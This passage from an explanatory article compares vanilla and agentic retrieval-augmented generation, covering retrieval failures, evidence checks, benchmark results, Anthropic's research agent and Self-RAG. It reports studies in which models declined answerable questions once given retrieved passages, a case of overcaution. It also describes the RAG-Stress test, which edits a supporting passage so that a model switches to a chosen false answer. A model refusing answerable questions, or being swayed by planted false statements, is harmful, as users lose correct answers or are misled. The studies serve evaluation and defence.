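# Vanilla and Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation: How Systems Choose Sources and Check Evidence

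## What does vanilla retrieval-augmented generation do, and where does it fail?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a corpus (a collection of documents), selects some text and gives it to a language model along with the question before the model answers. Without this text, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its numerical weights. That knowledge ends where the training data end, and it leaves out private material such as a company's contracts or a laboratory's unpublished results. The term dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues.

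Vanilla RAG, the simplest version, retrieves a fixed number of passages once for each question and passes them all to the model without checking them. It is the usual baseline for later designs, including agentic RAG, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for, where to look, and when to stop.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages, short pieces that are the usual unit of retrieval. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it splits ideas midway, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field. A rule can end up in one passage and its exception in the next.

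An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (often several hundred) arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system stores these vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones, commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

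*q* is the vector of the question and *d* is the vector of a passage. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The idea is older than learned embeddings. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, trace it to a 1975 model whose vectors held weighted word counts. A component called the retriever finds and ranks the passages, then returns the *k* nearest, where *k* is often five.

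Precision and recall measure how well the retriever did. Precision is the share of fetched passages that are relevant to the question, and recall is the share of all relevant passages in the corpus that the retriever fetched.

Last, the system puts the *k* passages in front of the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model (the generator) writes the answer. The 2020 design was a little subtler. Its generator worked with each passage separately, and one version of the system combined the results like this:

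$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a sum over the fetched passages *z*, each weighted in proportion to its retriever score. Today's vanilla systems mostly paste all the passages into one prompt instead. This is simpler and works with any model, but it discards the weights, so the generator has to infer which passages are relevant.

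### Why people use it

The main alternative to RAG is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new documents. Tang and colleagues list three drawbacks of fine-tuning: it becomes more expensive as the data grows, it can damage the model's existing abilities, and it requires access to the weights, which is unavailable for closed models. RAG doesn't change the weights. It also lets readers inspect the passages behind an answer, which they can't do with knowledge stored in weights.

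Retrieval can also compensate for a smaller model. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system used a 400-million-parameter generator and an index to answer 44.5% exactly right, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether a system could be updated by replacing its index. The test used 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system was asked who held each office, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then with one from 2018. It named the right person about 70% of the time when the index matched the year, so swapping the index updated its answers without retraining. With the 2016 index, however, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly, and it had no way to detect that the index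 was out of date.

### One question, five failures

Suppose a software company runs an assistant over its own documents, and a customer asks whether the refund period for annual plans has changed since last year. Last year's policy allowed 30 days, and the current one allows 14. The corpus contains both policies, because the company doesn't delete old ones, along with several pages about monthly plans. The assistant needs both policies to correctly answer that the period has changed from 30 days to 14.

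Vanilla retrieval-augmented generation searches even when the input doesn't require it. If the customer types "hello", the system still retrieves the five passages nearest to "hello", because it always returns five, even if none are relevant. The search wastes a little time and money, and at worst it leads the assistant to answer the greeting with refund terms.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant about refunds on an annual plan, and the retriever returns five passages about refunds on monthly plans. The passages share nearly all their vocabulary with the question, so their vectors are close to the question's vector, but they are irrelevant. The assistant may report the monthly rule as if it were the annual one, or say that it has no information.

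The retriever may also find last year's policy and miss the current one. The old policy is relevant but can't show whether anything has changed, so the evidence is insufficient. If the corpus has two relevant passages and only one is among the five retrieved, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1/2. A larger *k* might bring in the current policy, but it would probably also bring in more irrelevant monthly-plan pages.

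A worse failure is retrieving the wrong source. Suppose the superseded page still carries the heading "Our current refund policy". Its text is almost the same as the new version's, so their vectors are nearly identical, and cosine similarity doesn't take dates into account. The assistant reads the old page and answers that customers have 30 days. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept false statements in documents. It took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, edited one statement in a supporting passage to back a chosen false answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched about 20% of the time when told to trust the documents even where they looked mistaken, and about 8% of the time when it could rely on its own knowledge. The software company can't count on the lower rate,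 because the model already knew the answers to those trivia questions but has no knowledge of the company's refund terms to check the page against.

Finally, the assistant may find both policies and correctly say that the period fell from 30 days to 14, but cite only the current policy. That page gives the 14 days but doesn't mention the earlier period, so a customer who follows the link cannot confirm the change. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scored systems on whether the evidence they cited fully supported their claims. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 65.1 out of 100, and Alpaca, a small open model, scored 5.5.

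Vanilla RAG has no step that could catch any of these failures. It does not check whether a search is needed. It also has no check for relevance (whether the passage bears on the question), sufficiency (whether the evidence is enough to answer it), credibility (whether the source should be believed) or support (whether the statement follows from the page cited for it).

### When retrieval makes answers worse

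One might still expect the extra passages to do no harm on balance. Asai and colleagues' experiments are the well-known evidence that they can. They were testing a model that decides when to retrieve and grades what it finds, and for comparison they ran ordinary models with and without the top-ranked passages. These are the percentages correct, without retrieval and then with it:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
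| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 29.3 → 50.8 | 74.3 → 65.7 | 70.1 → 54.7 | 75.3 → 75.3 |
| Llama2-chat 13B | 20.0 → 51.8 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 49.4 → 52.1 | 38.4 → 37.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 24.4 → 46.1 | 61.3 → 66.9 | 55.5 → 51.1 | 54.9 → 57.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.6 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 64.1 | 49.8 → 40.2 | 45.0 → 48.0 |

The 1,399 PopQA questions used here were about obscure entities, whose Wikipedia pages drew fewer than 100 views a month. No model could answer many of them without retrieval, so retrieval could correct many answers and spoil few, and a passage containing the right name or date almost gives the answer. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examined retrieved text and similarly found that retrieval helped on factual questions mostly when it supplied one concrete year, number or name. On school mathematics problems, the passages mostly repeated the question or were irrelevant.

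Retrieval lowered ChatGPT's score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, but raised the scores of the weaker Alpaca models. ChatGPT already answered about three quarters of the questions correctly without retrieval, so the passages could help only with the remaining quarter and could mislead it on the rest. With retrieval, all four models scored between 59.8 and 66.9, a much narrower range than without it, which suggests that the passages were pulling all four scores towards a level set by the quality of the passages.

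In the PubHealth task, a model judges whether a claim about public health is true. It usually can't copy the verdict from a passage, and Asai and colleagues observe that models with plain retrieval do poorly on such tasks. This is only a tendency, since Llama2-chat gained slightly from retrieval.

These figures come from 2023 models and don't describe current ones, but the same effect appears in newer models. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) tested newer open models on 199 questions about biology papers, with the source paper for every question in the corpus. Qwen3.8-27B got 38.7% right with no documents and 21.1% with the top five. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6, fell from 33.7% to 12.6%. The score of gpt-oss-20b fell further, but mainly because most of its replies broke off before a final answer, so the drop is little evidence of how it handled the passages.

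The Qwen models mostly failed by refusing to answer. Qwen3.8 declined 4% of the questions when it had no documents and half of them when it had five. When it did answer, it was right about as often either way (40% and 42%). Fischer and colleagues suggest that when the right paper is not among the five, the lack of an answer in the other papers leads the model to refuse a question it would otherwise have guessed at.

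Whether that is a loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The scoring counts a refusal as an error, but Qwen3.8 was wrong on six attempts in ten without documents, so a company might well prefer the refusals. The comparison also puts vanilla RAG at a disadvantage because the five documents were abstracts, which often omit the detail needed to answer a question.

The instruction given to the model also affects its answers. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer only from the passages supplied. With retrieved passages, it was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% with no passages and a different instruction. Given true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" after retrieval.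 The study tested only this model on 37 distinct questions, so the percentages could easily shift, but chance is unlikely to explain a refusal in every run with off-topic passages.

Elsewhere, retrieval makes little difference. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten medical datasets and typically found gains within one or two points. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the corpus. The clearest improvement came on questions drawn from the PubMed research literature when the models also retrieved from PubMed.

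Retrieval can also improve answers substantially. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) reports that ordinary top-five retrieval raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 26.9% to 53.0% on Natural Questions. On ConditionalQA, whose questions concern government policy pages and so resemble the refund case, the score rose from 1.8% to 43.5%. The model had few correct answers to lose there because it knew almost nothing about the subject. When given the correct passages directly, the same model scored 65.3% on Natural Questions and 49.4% on ConditionalQA, so imperfect retrieval lowered its scores by about 12 and 6 points.

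Vanilla retrieval-augmented generation can lose accuracy by missing the right passage or by fetching other passages along with it. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) measures both effects in a test on combustion science. Accuracy was about 70% when the system fetched the source passage and about 50% when it did not. The 70% was still 17 points below the estimated ceiling, which the study attributes to the other passages in the prompt.

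Poor retrieved text can still mislead better generators. *RAGStress* (2026), a separate benchmark from the similarly named one above, tested five models on exam questions. They scored between 42.3% and 86.7% without documents, and all reached at least 98.6% with clean ones. Corrupted documents pushed several models below their scores without documents, and those scores did not predict how well a model would handle corruption. On questions about images, *M4-RAG* (2025) found that models kept 95–100% of their correct answers when the retrieved text was highly relevant, but only 40–60% when it was poor. The larger models were harder to mislead but also less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a good passage.

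## What makes a retrieval system agentic?

Vanilla RAG makes no decisions about the search and doesn't check the results. Some designers address this by adding modules to the pipeline: a router that decides whether the question needs a search, a rewriter that rephrases the question, and a reranker that reorders the retrieved passages by relevance. This is called enhanced RAG, and the designer still sets the order in which the modules run. In agentic RAG, the language model decides at run time how the search proceeds.

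*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares how an enhanced pipeline and an agent handle the same problems. To avoid needless searches, the pipeline compares each question with stored examples of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, and searches only if the question is in scope. The agent chooses whether to call the search tool. Because a short question often looks unlike the documents that answer it, the pipeline always writes a made-up answer and searches with that, while the agent decides whether and how to rewrite the question. When results are poor, the pipeline runs them through a reranker, and the agent can search again. Since both designs address the same problems, a list of a system's abilities won't show whether it is agentic.

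### Who decides the next step

Tang and colleagues define a system as agentic if the model itself decides the control flow of retrieval (which steps run, and in what order) while working on the question. The number of search rounds, components or tools doesn't matter.

Two systems in their review show why. MedRGAG, which answers medical questions, retrieves from several corpora, writes background documents to fill the gaps, and then selects a final set of evidence from both. Although it has several steps, they always run in the same order, so Tang and colleagues class it as linear. IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning. The model writes some reasoning, and the program uses that text as the next query. The model's text therefore shapes every query after the first, but the program controls when searches happen. A loop like this needs a rule for whether to continue, and that rule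 can stop it too early. An agent chooses what to do next as well as whether to continue.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction for language-model systems in general. Its article *Building effective agents* separates workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs the process.

Other definitions are looser. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) defines ordinary RAG as a system in which the model plays no part in retrieval, and agentic RAG as one in which agents decide what to retrieve. A pipeline in which a model rewrites every query as a fixed step fits neither definition. In *Data-Centric Perspectives on Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng, Huang and colleagues describe agents by what they do, which is to break a task into parts, send exploratory queries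 and refine the evidence over several rounds. Tang and colleagues would reply that a fixed program can also break up a question and run in a loop.

Tang and colleagues' distinction between fixed loops and agentic systems is unclear in some cases. FLARE, another system in the review, writes an answer sentence by sentence and searches whenever the model is unsure of the next one. The model provides the signal, but a designer wrote the rule that acts on it, and the review groups FLARE with the fixed loops. Tang and colleagues accept that models can have different degrees of control, from deciding only whether to retrieve to directing the whole search.

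In the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, people assemble the corpus beforehand and the agent never changes it. In the refund example, the software company's agent might work out that a policy page is out of date, but it can't take the page down, so the system will probably retrieve it again for the next customer's question.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's short definition of agents, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes approvingly, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". For retrieval, the loop looks roughly like this:

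```
state  = question
budget = 6
repeat:
    action = model chooses one of:
             search(source, query), open(page), answer(text)
    if action is answer(text):  return text
    if budget == 0:             return "I could not establish this"
    observation = run(action)
    state  = state + action + observation
    budget = budget - 1
```

The state holds the question and every action and result so far. The model reads the state and picks an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result (the observation) to the state for the next round. The loop stops when the model answers, or when it picks another action after the budget has run out.

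van Duijn and colleagues call the surrounding code the harness, and describe an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the state. Here it also enforces the budget, so even in an agentic system the designer still decides some things, including which tools exist and how many calls the model may make. Anthropic notes that a cap on the number of rounds is a common way to keep an agent under control.

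A survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) splits the model's choice into a thought and an action:

$$\pi(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)=\pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t\mid h_t)\cdot\pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

Here *h* is the history up to step *t*, *z* is the reasoning the model produces at that step, and *a* is the action it takes. The policy π gives the probability of each choice. The model reasons from the history, then chooses an action based on both the history and the reasoning. Vanilla RAG takes the same action for every question, so the model does not choose *a*.

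When a customer asks whether the refund period for annual plans has changed since last year, the model searches the policy pages for "annual plan refund period". It gets several pages about monthly plans and the superseded policy, which gives a 30-day period under the heading "Our current refund policy". That policy alone can't show whether the period changed, so the model searches again for updates to the annual policy and finds a page that gives 14 days. It opens both pages, where the dates show that the 30-day page is last year's, and answers that the period fell from 30 days to 14, with a link to each page. The two searches and two page openings use four of its six calls.

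The same loop can also produce a much worse run. After the first search, the model accepts the heading, answers that the period is 30 days and hasn't changed, and stops with five calls unused. The program has worked as written, because the loop lets the model look further but doesn't require it to, and has no instruction to test what it retrieves.

### Definitions that include checking

Some definitions of "agentic" include that testing. *AI Insights*, a UK government guidance note updated in March 2026, describes an agentic system as one that plans, reflects and repeats its work until it judges the result satisfactory. In the note's example, an agent fetches documents and drafts a report on renewable energy from a template. Simple functions that don't use a language model then test whether the required fields have content and whether dates and numbers are in the right form. Next, the model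 reviews the draft with more elaborate analysis functions, choosing those that suit each section from a set the designers have attached to the template. It finds the section on government policy thin and possibly out of date, searches for recent policy documents and revises the section. The cycle continues until the system judges the report complete.

This account includes checks for missing and outdated information but offers much less on checking whether a source is right. *AI Insights* warns that repeated retrieval can compound misinformation in the source data, and it recommends testing, data validation and a knowledge base that people keep up to date with verified information. These measures make sense for a government department with its own documents, but an agent searching the open web has no such knowledge base.

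*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader account. It describes a control layer that coordinates retrieval, validates information, calls tools and refines responses, and it includes reflection, in which an agent criticises and revises its own output, among its basic patterns. But the first and simplest architecture in its catalogue has no validation step. A single agent picks a source for each question (a database, a document search, the web or a recommendation engine), passes the results to a language model and returns the answer. This system would not count as agentic if the definition required validation.

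The definitions also classify well-known systems differently. Corrective RAG grades the passages it retrieves and searches the web when they are poor. Singh and colleagues count it as agentic because they present it as five agents, one each to retrieve, grade, rewrite the query, search elsewhere and write the answer. Ferrazzi and colleagues call it enhanced RAG, while Tang and colleagues discuss it among ways to refine retrieved text. In Self-RAG, the model decides whether to retrieve and also grades passages. Ferrazzi and colleagues call this enhanced RAG too, but Tang and colleagues consider it an early step towards agentic retrieval. Adaptive-RAG uses a small classifier to send each question to no search, one search or several. Singh and colleagues count it as agentic, and Tang and colleagues as routing.

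Defining "agentic" by control seems better here, because calling five fixed steps "agents" doesn't let any of them determine what happens next. This definition also makes it easier to find out where an improvement comes from, because it treats checking separately.

### Control without checks, and checks without control

A check, in the sense that matters here, is a test of the evidence or the answer whose result can change what the system does. A system can have checks whether or not the model controls the search, which gives four cases:

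| System | Does the model control the search? | Does anything check the evidence? | The refund question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla RAG | No | No | Answers from whichever five passages come back |
| Fixed pipeline with a passage grader | No | Yes | Drops the monthly-plan pages but keeps the superseded policy, which is on topic |
| Agent that uses whatever it finds | Yes | No | May find both policies, or may stop at the page headed "Our current refund policy" |
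| Agent that also checks | Yes | Yes | Can notice that it has only one policy, search again and compare the dates |

A grader in a fixed pipeline can trigger only the responses that its designer foresaw. If the response to poor passages is a web search, the pipeline searches the web even when the question is about a company's internal rules, which may not be there. An agent could instead search an archive of old policies, if it had access to one. But an agent without checks can do more damage than vanilla RAG, because a false statement from its first search can shape later queries. *AI Insights* warns about this kind of compounding error.

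The two properties overlap when an agent stops searching, because it has in effect judged its evidence to be enough. Every agent therefore makes at least an implicit judgement of sufficiency, which is probably why so many accounts don't separate control from checking. But an implicit judgement is a weak substitute for a test. It leaves no verdict to inspect and no threshold to adjust, and the model may stop for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent could repeat any search but did so only about 10% of the time.

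If an agent that checks its evidence scores higher than vanilla RAG, the improvement could come from the agent's control over retrieval or from the checks. To separate the two effects, an experiment must also test at least one intermediate system, either a fixed pipeline with the same checks or the same agent without them.

### Four checks and what they catch

The refund assistant could fail in five ways, and four of them call for a check on the evidence or the answer. The fifth is a needless search, such as when a customer types "hello". There is no evidence to check at that point, but either a router or an agent can prevent the failure by deciding not to search.

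| Failure in the refund example | Remedy | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system searches when the customer types "hello" | Decision whether to search | Does this message need documents? |
| The passages concern monthly plans | Relevance check | Does this passage bear on annual plans? |
| Only last year's policy turns up | Sufficiency check | Do these passages together show whether the period changed? |
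| The superseded page claims to be current | Credibility check | Should anyone believe this page about today's policy? |
| The answer cites only the new policy | Support check | Does the cited page show both the old period and the new one? |

The checks need different inputs. A relevance check can use just the question and one passage. A sufficiency check has to consider all the evidence together, because each passage may be relevant and the set still incomplete. A credibility check often needs more than the question and the passage, such as the page's date, its publisher or a second source that disagrees. A support check compares a statement with the source cited for it, so it can't run until the statement exists.

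Passing one check therefore does not guarantee passing another. The superseded policy is relevant to a question about refunds on annual plans. If the assistant answers that customers have 30 days and cites that page, the answer also passes a support check because the page does give 30 days, so only a credibility check could catch the error.

Descriptions of real systems sometimes confuse relevance with credibility. Singh and colleagues say that Corrective RAG ensures factuality by validating all the content it retrieves and generates, but the grader in their walk-through only sorts documents into relevant, ambiguous and irrelevant, so a false document on the right subject would pass. Their example of a hierarchical system comes closer to a credibility check. Before searching for investment advice, its top agent prioritizes reliable financial databases over less validated sources. Judging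 sources by type in advance takes little work, but it wouldn't catch a mistake inside a trusted database.

Some checks don't need a language model. The tests for missing fields and malformed dates in *AI Insights* are ordinary code, which makes them fast and predictable. A similar rule could reject any refund policy whose end date has passed, if the company had recorded that date.

### A deep research agent from start to finish

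A deep research agent searches over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Anthropic added one, called Research, to Claude in April 2025. *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) describes it as searching the web and the user's Google Workspace and returning an answer within minutes. Two months later, *How we built our multi-agent research system* explained the design and contrasted it with RAG that retrieves a static set of passages.

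A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach, and saves the plan to a memory outside its context (the text the model can read at once), so that the plan remains available if long research overflows the context. The lead agent then creates subagents and gives each one part of the task. One of Anthropic's examples asks for all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500. This task divides easily because subagents can look up each company's board independently.

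Each subagent runs its own loop, in parallel with the others and with its own context. It searches, evaluates the results and decides what to search for next. When it finishes, it sends only its findings to the lead agent, so the lead agent doesn't have to read every page the subagent opened. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it can change the plan or create more subagents. Once they are, the search loop ends and a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where each citation belongs. The user then receives the report with its citations.

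The designers steer these choices mainly through written instructions. According to jc-aiwiki's *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, a summary of prompts that Anthropic has published, a subagent's limit ranges from under 5 tool calls for an easy task to about 15 for a hard one. The prompts also include an instruction to stop once further searches find little new information. Limits like these addressed a problem in early versions, which sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, according to the passages that Willison quotes.

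The system is clearly agentic by Tang and colleagues' definition, since the models choose the subtasks, the queries and when to stop. However, a lead agent always starts and the citation agent always finishes. The system is also hard to classify neatly in Anthropic's own terms. *Building effective agents* lists a central model delegating to workers as a workflow, but adds that the central model chooses the subtasks according to the input.

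On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Both systems were agentic, so the figure reflects the benefit of using many agents instead of one and can't be credited to model control or checking.

Anthropic's system performs the four checks to very different degrees. Subagents judge relevance as they evaluate their results, and the lead agent judges sufficiency when it decides whether to continue. Anthropic addressed credibility later, after finding that its early agents preferred content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, to more authoritative sources that ranked lower. It added guidance on source quality to the prompts, so the same model that had made the poor choices still judges credibility. The citation agent partly checks support, because it has to find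 a source for each claim. However, it can't send an unsupported claim back for another search, as a full support check could, because the search loop has already ended when it begins.

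## How do Self-RAG and Corrective RAG choose and check passages?

Anthropic's subagents judge relevance as they read. Self-RAG (2023) and Corrective RAG (2024) instead check it in a separate step, which produces a result that a program can act on. Both used small models that are now well out of date, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the two systems as reference designs.

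The two systems give the check to different models: the generator itself in Self-RAG, and a small separate grader in Corrective RAG.

### Self-RAG's four labels

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Asai and colleagues added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, called reflection tokens, which record judgements instead of forming part of the answer. There are four types:

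| Type | What the model considers | What it judges | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve | The question and the answer so far | Would retrieved text help with the next sentence? | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
| IsRel | The question and one passage | Does the passage give useful information? | Relevant or irrelevant |
| IsSup | The question, the passage and the new sentence | Does the passage support the sentence? | Fully, partially or not at all |
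| IsUse | The question and the response | Is the response helpful, whether or not it is true? | 1 to 5 |

IsRel is a relevance check and IsSup is a support check. Self-RAG has no label for sufficiency or credibility.

In Self-RAG, the model writes its answer one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, it produces a Retrieve token that indicates whether to search. If no search is needed, it continues writing. Otherwise, the retriever fetches several passages, five by default. For each passage separately, the model rates its relevance, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and then rates how well the passage supports that sentence and how useful the response is. The program scores the candidates and keeps the two best versions of the answer so far. Self-RAG chooses a passage by comparing the sentences written from each one, whereas a reranker compares the passages before the model has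 written anything.

The designers can adjust how often the system searches. Instead of waiting for the model to write "yes", the program can look at the probabilities of the two answers and search when

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}>\delta$$

Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system can search even when "no" is more than three times as probable as "yes". They set it to 0 for a task that required citations, which makes the system search every time.

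### How the model learned to grade

Asai and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to label examples of each type, and collected between about 3,800 and 19,300 labels per type. They checked 20 examples of each type by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 19 of the 20 labels for both relevance and retrieval, 18 for support and 16 for usefulness.

The Self-RAG researchers then trained a critic, a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, to imitate GPT-4's labels. On examples it hadn't been trained on, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels and 93.5% of support labels, but only 80.2% of relevance labels. It matched 73.5% of usefulness labels, and many of the mismatches came from confusing a 4 with a 5.

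The critic labeled about 150,000 question-answer pairs, and a program inserted the labels and retrieved passages into the answers. Where a sentence needed evidence, the program chose a passage that the critic had marked as relevant and at least partly supportive. If there was none, it picked a passage at random, so the training data also included irrelevant and unsupportive passages.

Finally, Asai and colleagues trained the generator, a Llama 2 model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to predict the answers and labels together. They did not train it to predict the text of the passages, so it learned to use and grade passages without learning to write them. The finished system no longer needs the critic. However, it learned to judge relevance from the critic's labels, and the critic disagreed with GPT-4 on about one passage in five.

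### Scoring two passages

To choose between candidate sentences, Self-RAG adds the probability of the sentence to a weighted sum of the three critique scores:

$$f(y_t,d)=p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+1.0\,s_{\text{rel}}+1.0\,s_{\text{sup}}+0.5\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Here *x* is the question, *d* is the passage, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the candidate sentence and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the answer so far. The relevance score is the probability the model gives to "relevant" rather than "irrelevant". The support score is the probability of full support plus half the probability of partial support. The usefulness score is the average of the five grades, valued from −1 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and weighted by probability.

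Suppose a customer asks the software company how long the refund period for annual plans is. Passage A describes the annual plan and mentions refunds, but gives no period. From it the model writes "Customers have 30 days", which is a guess. Passage B is the current policy, and from it the model writes "Customers have 14 days". With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| | Passage A: relevant, no support | Passage B: relevant, full support |
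| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Relevance score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of full, partial and no support | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Support score | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Usefulness score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.35 = 1.85 | 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.35 = 2.45 |

Passage B wins because of the support score. Without it, the guess from passage A would win by 1.75 to 1.55, because both passages are equally relevant and the model gave the guess a higher probability.

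Users can change the weights without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on support, the citations became more accurate but the writing became less fluent. The program can also reject any sentence the model labels as unsupported.

Without a credibility label, the score can't distinguish the current policy from the superseded one. The formula is also less suited to questions that call for a comparison. If the customer asks whether the period has changed, no single passage can fully support a sentence comparing the two periods. The model would do better to state each period in its own sentence, supported by a different passage.

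### What the labels added

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with ordinary Llama 2 models that received retrieved passages. They also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Self-RAG's training questions and answers, without the labels or passages, and gave it passages only during testing. The last column shows how often the cited evidence fully supported the claim on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for longer answers.

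| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B with retrieval | 38.2 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 2.9 |
| The same, fine-tuned without labels | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 13B with retrieval | 45.7 | 47.0 | 30.2 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

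Much of Self-RAG's advantage in accuracy comes from fine-tuning rather than from checking passages. On PopQA, Self-RAG 7B beat the ordinary Llama 2 model by 16.7 points, but fine-tuning alone brought 10.5 of them. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning brought 17.8 of 19.3 points. These gains are not very surprising, since the ordinary model had no training in following instructions and scored only 30% on the true-or-false questions of PubHealth.

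Fine-tuning raised citation precision by only about two points, and Self-RAG raised it by another 62. The labels may not account for all of that 62-point gain, because the fine-tuned model's training included no passages to write from.

Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using a 7B version trained on 50,000 examples. The ASQA column here measures whether the answers were correct, on a sample of 150 questions:

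| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained with one passage per example and no labels | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Uses only the top-ranked passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Leaves out the support score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Searches only when the model writes "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
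| Never searches | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |

Training without the labels lowered scores by 14 points on ASQA but only 2.9 on PopQA. Leaving out the support score had little effect on whether answers were correct. Scores fell by 1.4 points on PopQA, or about 20 of its 1,399 questions, and by 1.5 points on ASQA, or about two questions' worth. This is consistent with the role of a support check, which mainly affects whether a reader can confirm the answer from its source.

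Using only the top-ranked passage lowered the PopQA score by 3.7 points. Some of that drop probably comes from having fewer passages, since the right answer may be in the second or third one. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between passages.

The largest loss on PopQA came from letting the model decide when to search. When the system searched only if the model wrote "yes", it scored 28.3, barely above the 24.7 it scored without searching. The threshold of 0.2 restored the other 17 points by making the system search more often than it did when it relied on the model's "yes". Although the system is known for deciding when to retrieve, most of the benefit on obscure facts came from this designer-chosen setting.

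Retrieving passages made almost no difference to Self-RAG on PubHealth, although it had lowered ChatGPT's score by 15 points. More training data also seems to have helped a lot. The 7B model trained on all 150,000 examples scored 54.9 on PopQA, 9.4 points above the version trained on 50,000.

Human annotators checked a small sample of the labels. They agreed with the relevance labels 95% of the time on PopQA and 90% on biographies, and with the support labels 90% of the time on PopQA and 85% on biographies. In one example, when asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model retrieved a passage about a different work, Sam Harris's essay *Lying*, and wrongly labelled it relevant. It named Harris as the author and labelled that answer fully supported.

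In another case, the model wrote that the British businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts, a private bank, since 2010. According to the passage, he had stepped down in 2015. The model labeled its own sentence as contradicted, so a program that enforced the label would have rejected the sentence.

Self-RAG also depended heavily on its passages. In a sample of correct answers to trivia and PopQA questions, Asai and colleagues found that 2% did not appear in the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for Alpaca and Llama2-chat models. Answers that appear in the passages are easier to check, but the low figure also suggests that the model can rarely answer correctly when the retriever fails.

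### Corrective RAG's evaluator and three actions

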